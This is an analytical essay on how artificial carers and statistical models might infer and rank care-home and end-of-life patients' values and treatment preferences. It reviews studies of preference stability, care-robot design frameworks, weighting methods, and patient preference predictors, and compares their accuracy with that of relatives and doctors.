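Slovic infers that people facing complex or unfamiliar decisions don't read their preferences off a "master list". So Mr Doyle may have no finished ranking for a carer to find. One carer might ask him to choose between hospital and home, and another might ask how many weeks of life he would give up to stay at home. The two carers could get opposite rankings even if both heard him correctly.

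A constructed preference may still be predictable. *Values and preferences* (2011) separates two meanings of "constructed". One is that a preference varies with context, which according to the article is true of all preferences. The other is that a person calculates it while choosing, which is a matter of degree and depends partly on experience. Most people have to calculate 17 × 24, but the answer is already fixed. Similarly, if Mr Doyle works out his view of a feeding tube from settled values and accurate facts, a carer who knew those values and facts might predict his view before he had formed it. *The Synthesis of Preference* also reports an objection from Simonson, another researcher on choice, that psychologists have overstated construction, and that many demonstrations of it may reflect the methods used and people's general difficulty in judging absolute values.

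### Whether broad values are steadier

The natural reply to Slovic is that an artificial carer should infer a patient's values and derive choices between treatments from them. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) give this some theoretical support in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, where they hold that people can't know what they want in every possible situation and have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. But the title describes these values as "labile", or liable to change, so a carer shouldn't assume that they are fixed.

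Eneslätt and colleagues found some evidence for the reply. They asked 52 people, most of them older and in good health, to pick and rank the ten most important of 37 cards describing what might matter at the end of life. Participants could also write their own cards. They did the exercise again five and a half to twelve months later. Typically 60% of a person's cards recurred, ranging from 20% to 80%. Two random draws of ten from 37 would share about 27%, so the choices were far from arbitrary.

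The reasons people gave seemed steadier than the cards they chose. One participant chose "to be free of pain" only in the second interview. In the first, they had left it out, explaining that a trustworthy doctor would take care of pain, breathlessness and anxiety. In both interviews, another participant traced their fear of breathlessness to a childhood memory of an uncle who punished them by locking them in a hot, dark drying closet. A carer who compared only the cards would miss this continuity and the reasons for it. Still, this finding rests on the researchers' close reading of interviews with twelve participants, none of whom was known to be near death.

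Etkind and colleagues studied much sicker people. Over six months, 82 frail patients with a median age of 84 rated six aims from 0 to 4: extending life, improving its quality, staying independent, being comfortable, supporting those close to them and keeping out of hospital. These aims are closer to values than to treatment choices. Depending on the aim, between 61% and 86% of patients kept their ratings within one point, but 82% changed their answer at least once when asked which aim mattered most.

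The patients mostly kept caring about the same things, but their top priorities kept changing order, which is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to rank values. A lenient measure explains some of the contrast, because a person who rates five aims as important can stay within one point on all of them over time and still struggle to say which matters most. Several aims may also matter about equally to many patients, in which case even skilful questioning would not produce a stable top choice.

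The main evidence against the reply is *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), a review of 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Broad goals, such as extending life or reducing pain, changed as often as preferences about particular treatments or the place of death. Studies with more rounds of questions found more change, by about seven percentage points for each extra round.

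This result weakens the reply without refuting it. The review counted any change as instability, so extra rounds of measurement gave patients more chances to be classed as unstable. At least one of the studies also measured goals as a trade-off between longer life and comfort. A patient who moves from one to the other has changed priorities but may still value both, which fits what Etkind and colleagues saw. Better evidence is scarce, because researchers have mostly asked about treatments. Of the 48 preference measurements that Robinson and colleagues counted, 26 concerned treatments and only four concerned general goals of care.

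### What a machine should infer

If preferences depend on the question and values don't come in a fixed order, designers have to decide what would make an artificial carer's inference correct. There are at least four candidates:

- What the patient says now. Mr Doyle says he doesn't want a drink. This is easy to check and treats him as the authority, but the answer depends on how and when the carer asks.
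- What the patient would say if informed. He may not know that a drink before six is unlikely to wake him at night. This target corrects for ignorance, but nobody can observe it, and somebody has to decide which facts he should hear.
- What the patient endorses on reflection. This is close to Frankfurt's test. It requires time and a patient who is well enough to reflect, and the reflection may create a view as well as uncover one.
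- What the patient does. Records of behaviour are plentiful, and Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, observes that welfare economics and recommender systems rely on them because they are simple and available everywhere, despite well-known problems. The residents who told researchers that they drank less than they would like show one such problem. A machine that learned only from their intake would conclude that they wanted less.

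A team in Zurich faced this problem when it tried to design an assistant for decisions about resuscitation. In *Up close and personal*, Biller-Andorno (2021) recalls that the ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists involved thought these decisions a good place to start because the patients can't speak for themselves, their wishes are often unknown, and the yes-or-no choice depends heavily on what they want. The assistant would output a code status, the instruction to staff on whether to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops.

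The team then found that it wasn't clear what to train the assistant to predict. It could predict the code status a patient had, the one they would have wanted, or the one that patient and doctor would probably have agreed on. It could instead predict whether staff would in fact attempt resuscitation, or which status would be best for the patient given the likely outcomes.

A patient's needs, preferences, values and interests can all differ. Hospitals have plenty of data on what staff did, but treatment may not reflect what a patient valued. *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation*, a 2023 study of dialysis patients, found that most of those who died during the study received fairly intensive care at the end, whether they had said they would value comfort or longer life. A model trained on their treatment would reproduce the hospital's usual practice rather than the patients' values.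 Substituted judgment requires predicting what patients would have wanted, but the patients who could confirm the prediction can no longer answer. Predicting what is best for a patient means predicting their interests, which requires a view about which outcomes are worth surviving for.

The team settled on a model that would need patients' preferences about specific outcomes, which advance care planning had only begun to collect. Someone would ask Mr Doyle how he would feel about surviving but never living at home again, or surviving with severe brain damage, instead of whether he wants resuscitation. He might be able to answer these personal questions, and doctors could then estimate how likely each outcome was, which he can't do himself. This brings the prediction closer to his values.

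But he has never lived with severe brain damage, so he would probably construct his answer on the spot, and a differently worded question might produce a different answer. Biller-Andorno hoped to build a pilot version but acknowledged that the project might fail, in which case conversation with patients and relatives would remain the gold standard. Any accuracy figure for such a system would depend on which of the five answers its designers counted as correct.

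## Ranking a patient's values

On most mornings a carer can respect everything Mrs Novak values, but not when the floor is wet and letting her wash alone risks another fall. The carer then needs a value ranking, which is an ordering or weighting of one patient's values that it uses to choose between ways of caring. Designers can build a ranking into an artificial carer before it meets any patients, or the carer can make one for each patient.

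### Ranking by designers

In value-sensitive design, engineers find out what matters to the people a technology affects and take account of it throughout their work. Critics objected that the method gives no grounds for choosing some values over others. Van Wynsberghe (2012) turned to care ethics for those grounds and proposed care-centred value-sensitive design in *Designing Robots for Care*. Its values are Tronto's attentiveness, responsibility and competence, together with reciprocity, which gives the patient an active part in the care.

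Van Wynsberghe's *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (2016) lists six steps. For a robot that helps with washing, they would go like this:

1. Researchers visit the nursing home and describe how bathing works now, including the place, the task and the people involved.
2. They analyse how the care values show up in it and who is responsible for what, describing real baths and not ideal ones.
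3. They describe the robot's appearance and abilities, including what it can do without human help.
4. They describe bathing again with the robot present, by observation if possible, or on paper if the robot is still a prototype.
5. They compare the two descriptions, looking at roles, relationships between people, new interactions with the robot, and the care values.
6. They recommend changes to the robot, to the way the home introduces it, or to policy.

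A team using this method might notice that the robot would take away Mr Reid's only conversation before lunch. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* (2024) calls the method arguably the most developed attempt to assess assistive robots by care ethics. But researchers seem to have discussed it more than they have used it, since *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reports that no known empirical study has followed it.

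In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis at Delft, Landuyt (2026) worked inside a Dutch robotics company on a robot that carries goods along corridors. Interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers showed that the two groups used the same words differently. Engineers thought a robot showed reciprocity if it clicked or lit up when someone pressed a button, while care staff used the word for a relationship in which both sides adapt. To bridge such gaps, Landuyt translated each of three care values (responsiveness, attentiveness and justice) into a norm and then into a technical requirement. Responsiveness became the norm that people should be able to tell from the robot's movement what it is about to do. The robot could slide sideways, which was efficient but hard to predict, so Landuyt made it turn before setting off.

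The navigation code that Landuyt inherited already contained a ranking, with a weight of −11.0 (a reward, in that code) for moving consistently around people and 2.0 for progress towards the goal. Both were constants that nobody could change without editing the program. These weights don't show that the robot valued politeness 5.5 times as much as efficiency, as Landuyt concludes, because the effect of a weight also depends on how much the quantity it multiplies can vary. If one route scored 0.1 higher on politeness and another scored 1 higher on progress, the robot would take the second, since 11 × 0.1 is 1.1 and 2 × 1 is 2. But Landuyt is right that somebody had made an ethical trade-off and left it where no carer would find it. *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2018) describes a cruder ranking, in which programmers set a robot's priorities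 by the order in which they list its plans in a file.

When Landuyt showed 20 people the standard navigation program and a more yielding one, their preferences depended on where they worked or lived. In hospital settings they preferred the standard program because it kept to its lane, and often described the yielding one as erratic. In the care home they preferred the yielding program and thought the standard one showed a lack of reciprocity by stopping and waiting. Landuyt therefore recommends different settings for hospitals and care homes, though the thesis reverses the safety margins between a table, where the care home's are wide, and the text that follows, where they are narrow. Separate settings for each institution are an improvement, but they don't account for differences between people in the same institution, such as Mrs Novak and Mr Reid.

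Rankings by designers also depend on who makes them. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a framework by Sorell and Draper that puts autonomy above safety, privacy and three other values. Older adults and carers in focus groups agreed, except when safety was at risk. But when another team asked experts from the care and robotics industries to rank the social benefits of care robots, technological innovation came near the top and autonomy near the bottom. The two groups were answering different questions, so their answers don't flatly contradict each other, but a company that consulted only the industry experts would still build a rather different robot.

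Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* that designers cannot resolve every conflict by adding higher-order rules, such as "privacy gives way to safety". They say that nobody can foresee every situation, and that rules for overriding other rules are likely to create new conflicts.

### A separate list for each patient

Poulsen and Burmeister (2019) argue in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots* that designers shouldn't make most of these trade-offs. They accept the argument from care ethics that carers decide what is good as they give care, and infer that values must be ranked during care too. They propose the Attento, a care robot that adjusts its conduct to each patient's priorities.

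An Attento's designers fix some of its values, which Poulsen and Burmeister call intrinsic because they are the goals of a care practice. Extrinsic values concern how a patient wants the carer to behave while pursuing those goals, and most of them go into a priority list for that patient. For bathing, Poulsen and Burmeister count hygiene, safety and privacy as intrinsic, and independence, social connectedness and quietness as extrinsic. Mrs Novak and Mr Reid would both get clean and safe baths, but hers would be quiet and his would include football. Designers would still make some choices for all patients, such as how fast the robot's arm moves.

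The robot checks each patient's list in four ways:

- by asking the patient or their guardian;
- by listening for anything either of them volunteers about the patient's values;
- by conferring with other carers;
- by reviewing its own interpretation of what it has learned.

These checks can catch different mistakes. Mrs Novak can correct the robot herself on a good morning. A night nurse may know things she has never mentioned, but may also pass on a misunderstanding. The robot could review its own interpretation of her and find a contradiction, but this would add no new evidence.

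The division between fixed and adjustable values is not always clear. Mrs Novak values washing herself for its own sake, not as a means to being clean, so "extrinsic" is the wrong word for it. Poulsen and Burmeister also treat privacy as fixed in their bathing example but let the patient rank it in their main scenario, which is about delivering medicine. The patient in that scenario is half dressed, so the obvious reason for protecting privacy in the bath applies there too. This weakens the possible reply that each care practice has its own fixed values.

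Poulsen and Burmeister count freedom and human rights as fixed, but consent is also on the adjustable list. Mr Reid may not mind people straightening his blankets without asking, but that doesn't mean he has agreed to everything else. A robot that moved consent to the bottom of his list could easily assume he had.

### The robot at the door

In the scenario, a patient has woken late for their medicine and is getting out of bed, only partly dressed. The robot is outside the closed door and has to choose between knocking and letting itself in. It assumes that the patient is awake but doesn't know that they are only partly dressed. Its overall goal is the patient's wellbeing.

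The robot knocks if the patient values privacy most. It also knocks if they value independence most, after considering calling a human carer and deciding against it. The third patient likes people to drop in unannounced, and ranks social connectedness first, independence and autonomy second, respect third, consent and privacy fourth, and dignity last. For this patient, the robot lets itself in and reminds them to take the medicine.

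Poulsen and Burmeister add that if privacy or dignity had been in the "highly valued" category, the robot would probably have knocked or sent in a person instead. So values below the top one can change what the robot does. But Poulsen and Burmeister give no rule for how much a lower value counts, or how many it takes to outweigh the top one.

The robot also infers that because the patient likes unexpected visits, the patient would like one now. But someone can enjoy company and still want time to get dressed first. Knocking and calling out a greeting would give this patient nearly as much company and much more privacy.

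### What the Attento study tested

Poulsen and Burmeister studied the Attento without building one. In June and July 2017, they showed a design and three scenarios to four experts: a registered nurse, a robotics academic, a computer ethicist and a computer scientist. Three of them agreed that the framework was sensitive to patients' values and would deliver good, customised care. All four objected to a robot offering comfort. They also thought it unethical for the robot to persuade patients to take their medicine, so Poulsen and Burmeister removed direct attempts at persuasion before the next phase. The computer scientist warned that a robot that kept checking its list with the patient could become "insufferable".

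An online survey in August and September 2017 then drew 102 respondents, of whom 50 completed it. Respondents imagined themselves as the older person in two scenarios, with a different value ranked first each time. Of the 50:

| Scenario | Value ranked first | Felt respected | Would trust the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other scenario | Autonomy | 45 | 40 |
| Other scenario | Respect | 40 | 30 |
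| Other scenario | Dignity | 20 | 35 |
| Robot at the door | Privacy | 45 | 48 |
| Robot at the door | Independence | 41 | 39 |
| Robot at the door | Social connectedness | 38 | 37 |

The result for dignity is odd. Only 20 people felt the robot had respected how they wanted to be treated, yet 35 would trust its decision, so at least 15 trusted the decision without saying it respected them. They may have thought the robot was right about their health but wrong about what dignity requires. Poulsen and Burmeister don't print the dignity scenario, so readers can't check. Whatever the explanation, a patient's trust in an artificial carer is poor evidence that the carer has understood them.

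Of those who completed the survey, 66% said they were likely or very likely to use such a robot, and 82% wanted to be able to change how it makes decisions. Poulsen and Burmeister think patients would have this control through their lists. But they also claim that an Attento would be conscious, and say that patients therefore probably couldn't examine or change how it reasons.

Only 12 of the people who completed the survey were aged 50 to 79. Ten of them were likely or very likely to use the robot, which is encouraging but weak evidence about nursing-home residents. The survey also supplied the correct ranking in every case, so it tested whether people liked what a robot did once it knew their priorities, not whether it could infer them.

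### Why an order is not enough

Suppose the Attento's third patient could put numbers on four of their values. Company (social connectedness) gets a weight of 0.35, independence 0.25, privacy 0.22 and dignity 0.18, which adds up to 1. The robot then scores each act from 0 to 1 on how well it serves each value:

| Value | Weight | Entering | Knocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
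| Independence | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Privacy | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Dignity | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.48 | 0.77 |

Each total is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its weight. For entering, the total is (0.35 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.22 × 0.1) + (0.18 × 0.1) = 0.48.

Under a strict order, a lower value matters only when two actions tie on every value above it. Company comes first and entering scores better on company, so the robot goes in, no matter how badly entering scores on the other three values. But knocking scores much higher on the weighted sum.

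The same order can also support either act, depending on the weights. A patient who cared far more about company might have weights of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The order hasn't changed, but entering now scores 0.72 and knocking about 0.68. A robot that has only the order can't tell these two patients apart, and it would be wrong to treat them alike.

Even with weights, a real robot would have to estimate the scores, which are invented here. The privacy score for entering, for example, depends on whether the patient is dressed. A weighted sum also lets enough of one good outweigh any amount of harm to another, so it needs fixed limits. The Attento's fixed values could serve as those limits if its designers could decide which values to fix.

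### Measuring weights

Health economists have measured weights for decades, mostly to compare states of health. They usually put each state on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Three of their methods could be adapted to an individual patient.

In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living in a given state of health for certain and a treatment that would either restore full health or kill them at once. The interviewer varies the treatment's chance of success until the person can't decide. Suppose Mrs Novak were otherwise in full health but needed help with washing for the rest of her life. If she can't decide when the chance of success is 95%, her life with help has a value of 0.95.

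In the time trade-off, a patient chooses between a longer life in a given health state and a shorter one in full health. If Mrs Novak finds ten years with help and eight years without it equally good, then a year with help is worth 8/10, or 0.8, of a year without it to her.

She has now given two values for the same life. This is common, because most people dislike gambling with death and so give higher values in the standard gamble. Slovic found the same problem with bets, and an artificial carer that used only one method wouldn't notice it.

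A discrete choice experiment is closer to everyday care because it doesn't ask people to risk their lives over small things like a noisy radio. People choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways, and a statistical model finds the weights that best explain their choices. A carer might offer Mrs Novak a quiet bath at ten or a chatty one at eight, then vary the time, the helper and the noise. Researchers usually pool answers from hundreds of people, which gives average weights. A dozen choices from Mrs Novak alone would give only rough estimates of her weights. Adding other people's answers to the model can make these estimates more precise, but they then partly reflect the average resident. An artificial carer could also estimate weights from what she does, without asking her.

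### Values that resist a common scale

All these methods assume that a patient's values fit on one scale. The philosopher Ruth Chang gives reasons to doubt this in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). Suppose Mr Doyle is choosing between dying at home, where his daughter would look after him, and dying in a hospice, where nurses could treat his pain at night. After careful thought, he finds neither better.

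Home and hospice don't seem to be equally good for the patient, although neither is better. If they were equal, any small improvement to one should settle the choice. For example, if both were worth 0.70 and a room with a nicer view added 0.01 to the hospice, he should prefer the hospice by 0.71 to 0.70. But when the hospice offers him such a room, he is as torn as before.

Chang disagrees with the philosophers who conclude that such options can't be compared. A home could be so cold and chaotic that the hospice was plainly better. If that home were improved a little at a time until it matched Mr Doyle's actual home, it would be strange if one small improvement suddenly made the home and the hospice impossible to compare. Chang therefore thinks that options can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. In later work she argues that someone facing such a choice can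 create a new reason for one option by committing to it. If she is right, a machine that reported "hospice, by 0.71 to 0.70" would be presenting the answer as something it had discovered, when it was still up to Mr Doyle.

One reply is that Mr Doyle doesn't know exactly how good the options are. Even if both have exact values, he wouldn't notice an improvement of 0.01 if his estimate of each could be out by 0.05. This explains many hard choices, particularly between places a person has never stayed. It explains less well why people can also be torn about matters on which they are the authority, such as which of two drinks they would enjoy more.

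The philosopher John Broome offers a different explanation, that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. Nothing settles whether the hospice is better, just as nothing settles exactly how many hairs a bald man can have, so there is no need for a fourth relation. On either Chang's view or Broome's, Mr Doyle has no exact weights for a carer to find.

A man who is torn about where to die must still choose a place, so his choosing home doesn't show that he ranked it higher. This is a problem for the reply, which economists might give, that people make such trade-offs all the time and their choices reveal the weights.

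An artificial carer can handle much of this by working with a range of weights instead of a single set, so Chang's argument is a serious problem only for a machine that must always pick the best option. At the door, knocking is the best option unless company has more than about two-thirds of the total weight (if the other three values keep their proportions). The robot can therefore knock without knowing the patient's exact weights, or whether exact weights exist. If plausible weights for Mr Doyle favour different places, the carer should leave the choice to him.

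Some people also refuse to trade off certain values. A woman who, for religious reasons, won't let a man wash her may find it insulting to be asked how much earlier her bath would have to be for her to accept one. The carer should treat her refusal as a limit on what it may offer, not as a preference with a very large weight.

### The moral avatar

In *Machine Ethics in Care*, Misselhorn (2024) starts from the failings of earlier machines to develop a different way to give each patient their own ranking. She examines work by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who scored a carer's possible acts from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (strong fulfilment) against three duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good.

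In Misselhorn's example, a patient refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons and understands the consequences, which are not too serious. Accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy and −1 for each of the other two duties. Continuing to persuade the patient scores −1 for autonomy and +1 for each of the others. If all three duties count equally, accepting totals 0 and persuading totals 1, so the carer should keep trying. If autonomy counts double, accepting totals 2 and persuading totals 0, so the carer should accept the refusal.

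The Andersons left such choices to ethics experts. Their program derived a principle from four cases the experts had decided, and this principle gave the right answer in the other 14. They later put the principle into a small Nao robot that reminds people to take medicine. Misselhorn objects that experts have no special authority over how someone else weighs their own values, and that the principle applies rigidly to every patient. Misselhorn also doubts that dignity, privacy and play can all be reduced to these three duties, or that anyone can quantify them and offset one against another.

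Misselhorn's alternative is a "moral avatar", an artificial carer that serves as an extension of its user's moral character. Designers begin with a set of values from the capability approach and use interviews or focus groups to find out what those values mean to people who need care. Each user then chooses between options in scenarios where the values conflict. For example, they decide how soon the robot should intervene if they haven't moved for a while, or whether it should report their medical condition to a hospital all the time. The system infers from these choices which values the user ranks highest, and keeps adjusting this profile as it cares for the user. The user can override its decisions at any time.

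The scenarios work much like a discrete choice experiment, so they could yield weights as well as an order, which is an advantage over the Attento's list, though Misselhorn doesn't say how to calculate the weights. Misselhorn prefers explicit questions to inference from behaviour because collecting behavioural data could violate users' privacy, and because answering questions lets users exercise their own moral judgement.

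The moral avatar would suit fewer people, though, because Misselhorn intends it for people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired. It might suit Mr Doyle while his mind is clear, but not Mrs Novak once she has dementia. An Attento could at least ask her guardian and her other carers. The right to override the avatar also protects users less than it seems to, since Misselhorn expects it to decide for them when they can't. For example, a user who has fainted can't correct a robot that has misread their profile.

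### What engineers have built since 2019

Engineers have built parts of what the Attento would need, mostly for household robots. *COMMET* (2025) describes a mobile robot that must decide what to do when it finds a door closed or someone using the space it needs. A language model, GPT-4o (now superseded), reads five earlier cases involving the same user, each with an image and a level of urgency, and predicts which option the user would prefer. The prompt includes a warning that preferences may vary with the context. The robot doesn't explicitly rank the user's values, so the user would have no list to inspect or correct.

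*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) bears on the computer scientist's worry about an insufferable robot. Before asking a question, the household agent considers several sets of preferences the user might have. It predicts how a user with each set would answer and estimates how much the answer would help it do the task better. An Attento could make the same calculation at the door, and if every plausible ranking of the patient's values favoured knocking, it would have no reason to ask about them first.

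Most care robots will serve more than one person. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) presents a method for cases where users disagree. It represents their preferences as arguments for and against each option, and an algorithm weighs the arguments to choose an option. The Attento has a list for each patient but no rule for when Mr Reid wants the radio on and Mrs Novak, in the next room, wants it off.

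*RobotValues* (2026) is a benchmark for household robots facing conflicts between values. Its instructions for generating test cases require one concrete action for each value and forbid any action that tries to satisfy all of them at once. Each action must leave at least one competing concern partly unresolved. This makes it easier to see which value a robot puts first. But good carers often avoid the conflict, for instance by knocking and calling out a greeting. A robot gets no credit for thinking of that in a test built on these rules.

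## Predicting a patient's choice from what similar people choose

The Attento and the moral avatar learn a patient's ranking from the patient or from people who know them. If Mr Doyle's heart stops tonight, he won't be able to rank anything, and his daughter may have only minutes to say what he would have wanted. A machine could instead predict his choice from what similar people chose. Whether that would help depends on how well relatives and doctors predict patients' choices without it.

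### How often relatives and doctors are right

Relatives predict patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report this figure from their 2006 review of 16 studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that the surrogates did better on questions about the patient's current health (79%) than about dementia (58%).

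In those studies, neither surrogates whom patients had chosen nor those who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand were more accurate than next of kin.

A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), found similar accuracy for dementia, with a median of 71% and a range from 33% to 100%. The studies it lists disagree about whether talking with the patient improves predictions. In one with 300 pairs, surrogates who had talked with the patient in detail about end-of-life care had nearly twice the odds of predicting correctly. In another with 2,750 pairs, discussion reduced surrogates' uncertainty but not how often they were wrong. Both extremes of the accuracy range come from one study of 14 pairs, where every surrogate who watched a video of advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only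 heard a description. Some relatives may know the patient well but have little idea what the illness is like.

Relatives also overestimate how well they know a patient's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over with those of their partners. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Only 7.5% were wrong about whether living without pain mattered to their partner, but 41.8% were wrong about whether their partner cared about choosing where to die. Mr Doyle's daughter could easily misjudge his wishes about the hospice even if she understands his wishes about pain.

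Surrogates probably make some errors because they draw on their own values. In October 2026, Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* reported a study in which nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old and judged what the surrogate should choose. People who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it. Respondents endorsed it in 39.8% of cases when the patient had previously had normal cognition and 21.5% when the patient had dementia. Dementia lowered the figure by 18.6 percentage points even when the patient had an advance directive requesting such treatment. Real surrogates may rely less on their own values, since the respondents were judging fictional strangers, but the result for directives is worrying because respondents had been told what the patient wanted.

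Several studies that Shalowitz and colleagues cite suggest that doctors are worse than relatives at predicting what patients want. In *Patients' Preferences Matter* (2012), Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn use the term "silent misdiagnosis" for a doctor's mistake about what a patient wants. In one of their examples, doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Hospital records may be no better. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which the orders in patients' records matched their stated preferences only 30.2% of the time.

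### How researchers test a prediction

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know what the patient wants, so they study people who can still say. A typical study has three steps:

1. Researchers describe a situation to someone who has capacity, such as a stroke that has left them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. They ask whether the person would want treatment.
2. They describe the same situation separately to a surrogate, who predicts the person's answer.
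3. They count how often the two answers match.

A machine can replace the surrogate in the second step, which allows a fair comparison of the two. But more than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review concerned treatments that save or sustain life, so the 68% may not apply to decisions about baths or meals.

The method also tests predictions of what people say about an illness they are only imagining. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* (Belanger, 2025) quotes the palliative care doctor R. Sean Morrison, who argues that such answers don't correlate with the decisions people make when the time comes, and that better prediction can't fix this. Patients' answers also change over time, so a model that correctly predicts what Mr Doyle would say in March could be wrong about what he would say in September.

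Researchers can rarely check a prediction for a patient who has already lost capacity. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, give four reasons. There may be no record of what the patient thought. The patient can't confirm the prediction now. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask later. And a patient who recovers may give a different answer from the one they would have given before the illness.

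Belanger reports that Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, who is working towards a predictor at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and can say whether it was right. Emily Moin, an intensive care doctor, objects that what people say after they recover doesn't accurately show what they would have said earlier. Survivors are also an unusual group, since someone saved by resuscitation has an obvious reason to approve of it.

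Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who, in hindsight, were close to losing capacity. Researchers would predict these people's choices from earlier data alone, then compare the predictions with what the patients said shortly before losing capacity and, if they recovered, afterwards. This would be closer to real cases than a survey of healthy people, though it would leave out anyone whose last recorded opinion was years old.

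### The patient preference predictor

In a 2007 article, Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a rule that used no personal information about a patient could predict the patient's choices as accurately as a relative could. They based the rule on opinion surveys, including one in which 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. Many scenarios gave no exact odds, so the researchers predicted refusal when the description was gloomy and acceptance when it was hopeful.

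The rule was right in 78.5% of cases. Surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases, even though they knew the patients. Both did better than the usual 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. The rule gives every patient in a scenario the same answer, so its accuracy in that scenario is the share of patients who chose that answer.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version in *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients* (2014). Their patient preference predictor (P3) is a statistical model that predicts a patient's treatment choice from the choices of similar people. It would work like this:

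1. Researchers survey a large number of people who have capacity. They ask which treatments each person would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as age, sex and religion.
2. They analyse which characteristics go with which choices, and how strongly.
3. When a patient loses capacity without leaving clear instructions, a clinician enters the patient's condition, the possible treatment and the patient's characteristics.
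4. The P3 calculates the probability that the patient would have chosen the treatment.
5. The surrogate and the clinicians consider that probability together with whatever they know about the patient.

One standard method for the calculation is logistic regression, which starts with the odds for a reference group and multiplies them by a factor for each characteristic. Suppose 65% of childless people in their sixties want resuscitation. The odds are 65 to 35, or about 1.86. If being over 80 halved the odds and having children raised them by 40%, Mr Doyle's odds would be 1.86 × 0.5 × 1.4, or 1.3. That is a probability of about 57%. (All these numbers are invented.)

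The 57% would be more useful to his daughter than a bare "yes", because she could see that people like him are almost evenly divided. Accuracy figures lose this information because they count both 57% and 95% as "yes". Researchers can test whether the probabilities are right by checking calibration. If the predictions are well calibrated, about 57 in 100 patients given a prediction of 57% will want the treatment. Researchers often skip this check. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024) reviews 68 studies of a related task, predicting how patients will rate their own health after treatment, and finds that only 24 assessed calibration.

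### The first machine-learning version

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first P3 to use machine learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns in data without researchers having to specify them. They used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of people aged 50 and over. They tried to predict whether each participant would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped.

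They trained three models. Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast by an AI researcher and an emergency doctor, gives examples of what went into each:

- The simple model used demographic data, such as age, sex and number of children.
- The clinical model added information that health records are likely to contain, such as illnesses and smoking.
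- The personalised model added values and temperament, such as how much it matters to a person not to die alone, how often they pray and how lonely they are.

Starke and colleagues divided the participants into five groups, trained each model on four of them and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had been tested. This prevents a model from scoring well by memorising the people it learned from. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' partners. But all the participants came from one survey in one country, so the models might do worse elsewhere.

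Code & Cure gives approximate accuracy figures of 58% for the partners, more than 60% for the simple model and more than 70% for the personalised model. Only about 800 participants had a partner in the study, and many partners answered that they didn't know.

Those "don't know" answers probably account for much of the models' lead. In Meier and colleagues' sample from the same survey, 27.3% of people were wrong about whether their partner wanted resuscitation, and others said they had no idea. If about 58% were right, then about 15% had no idea, and those who gave an answer were right about 68% of the time (58 out of 85). This estimate is rough because it combines two samples, but it suggests that partners who answer do nearly as well as the best model. Saying "I don't know" can also be useful, since it gives a doctor a reason to look for other evidence.

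The strongest predictors were demographic facts such as age and sex, not values. Values may still have a substantial effect on people's choices that the survey questions didn't capture. For example, more than 90% of Meier and colleagues' respondents rated being able to communicate as important or very important, and an answer that nearly everyone gives can't distinguish people who want resuscitation from people who don't. More specific questions might have predicted choices better.

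*Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, another analysis of the Swiss survey, also found that only 9.3% of respondents knew how unlikely a 70-year-old is to survive after resuscitation outside a hospital. Those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to decline it, after adjusting for other differences. A model could therefore correctly predict what Mr Doyle would tell a survey and still be wrong about what he would choose if he knew the odds. The survey also asked people whether they would want resuscitation in their current health, which was good for most of them, whereas Mr Doyle is dying of cancer.

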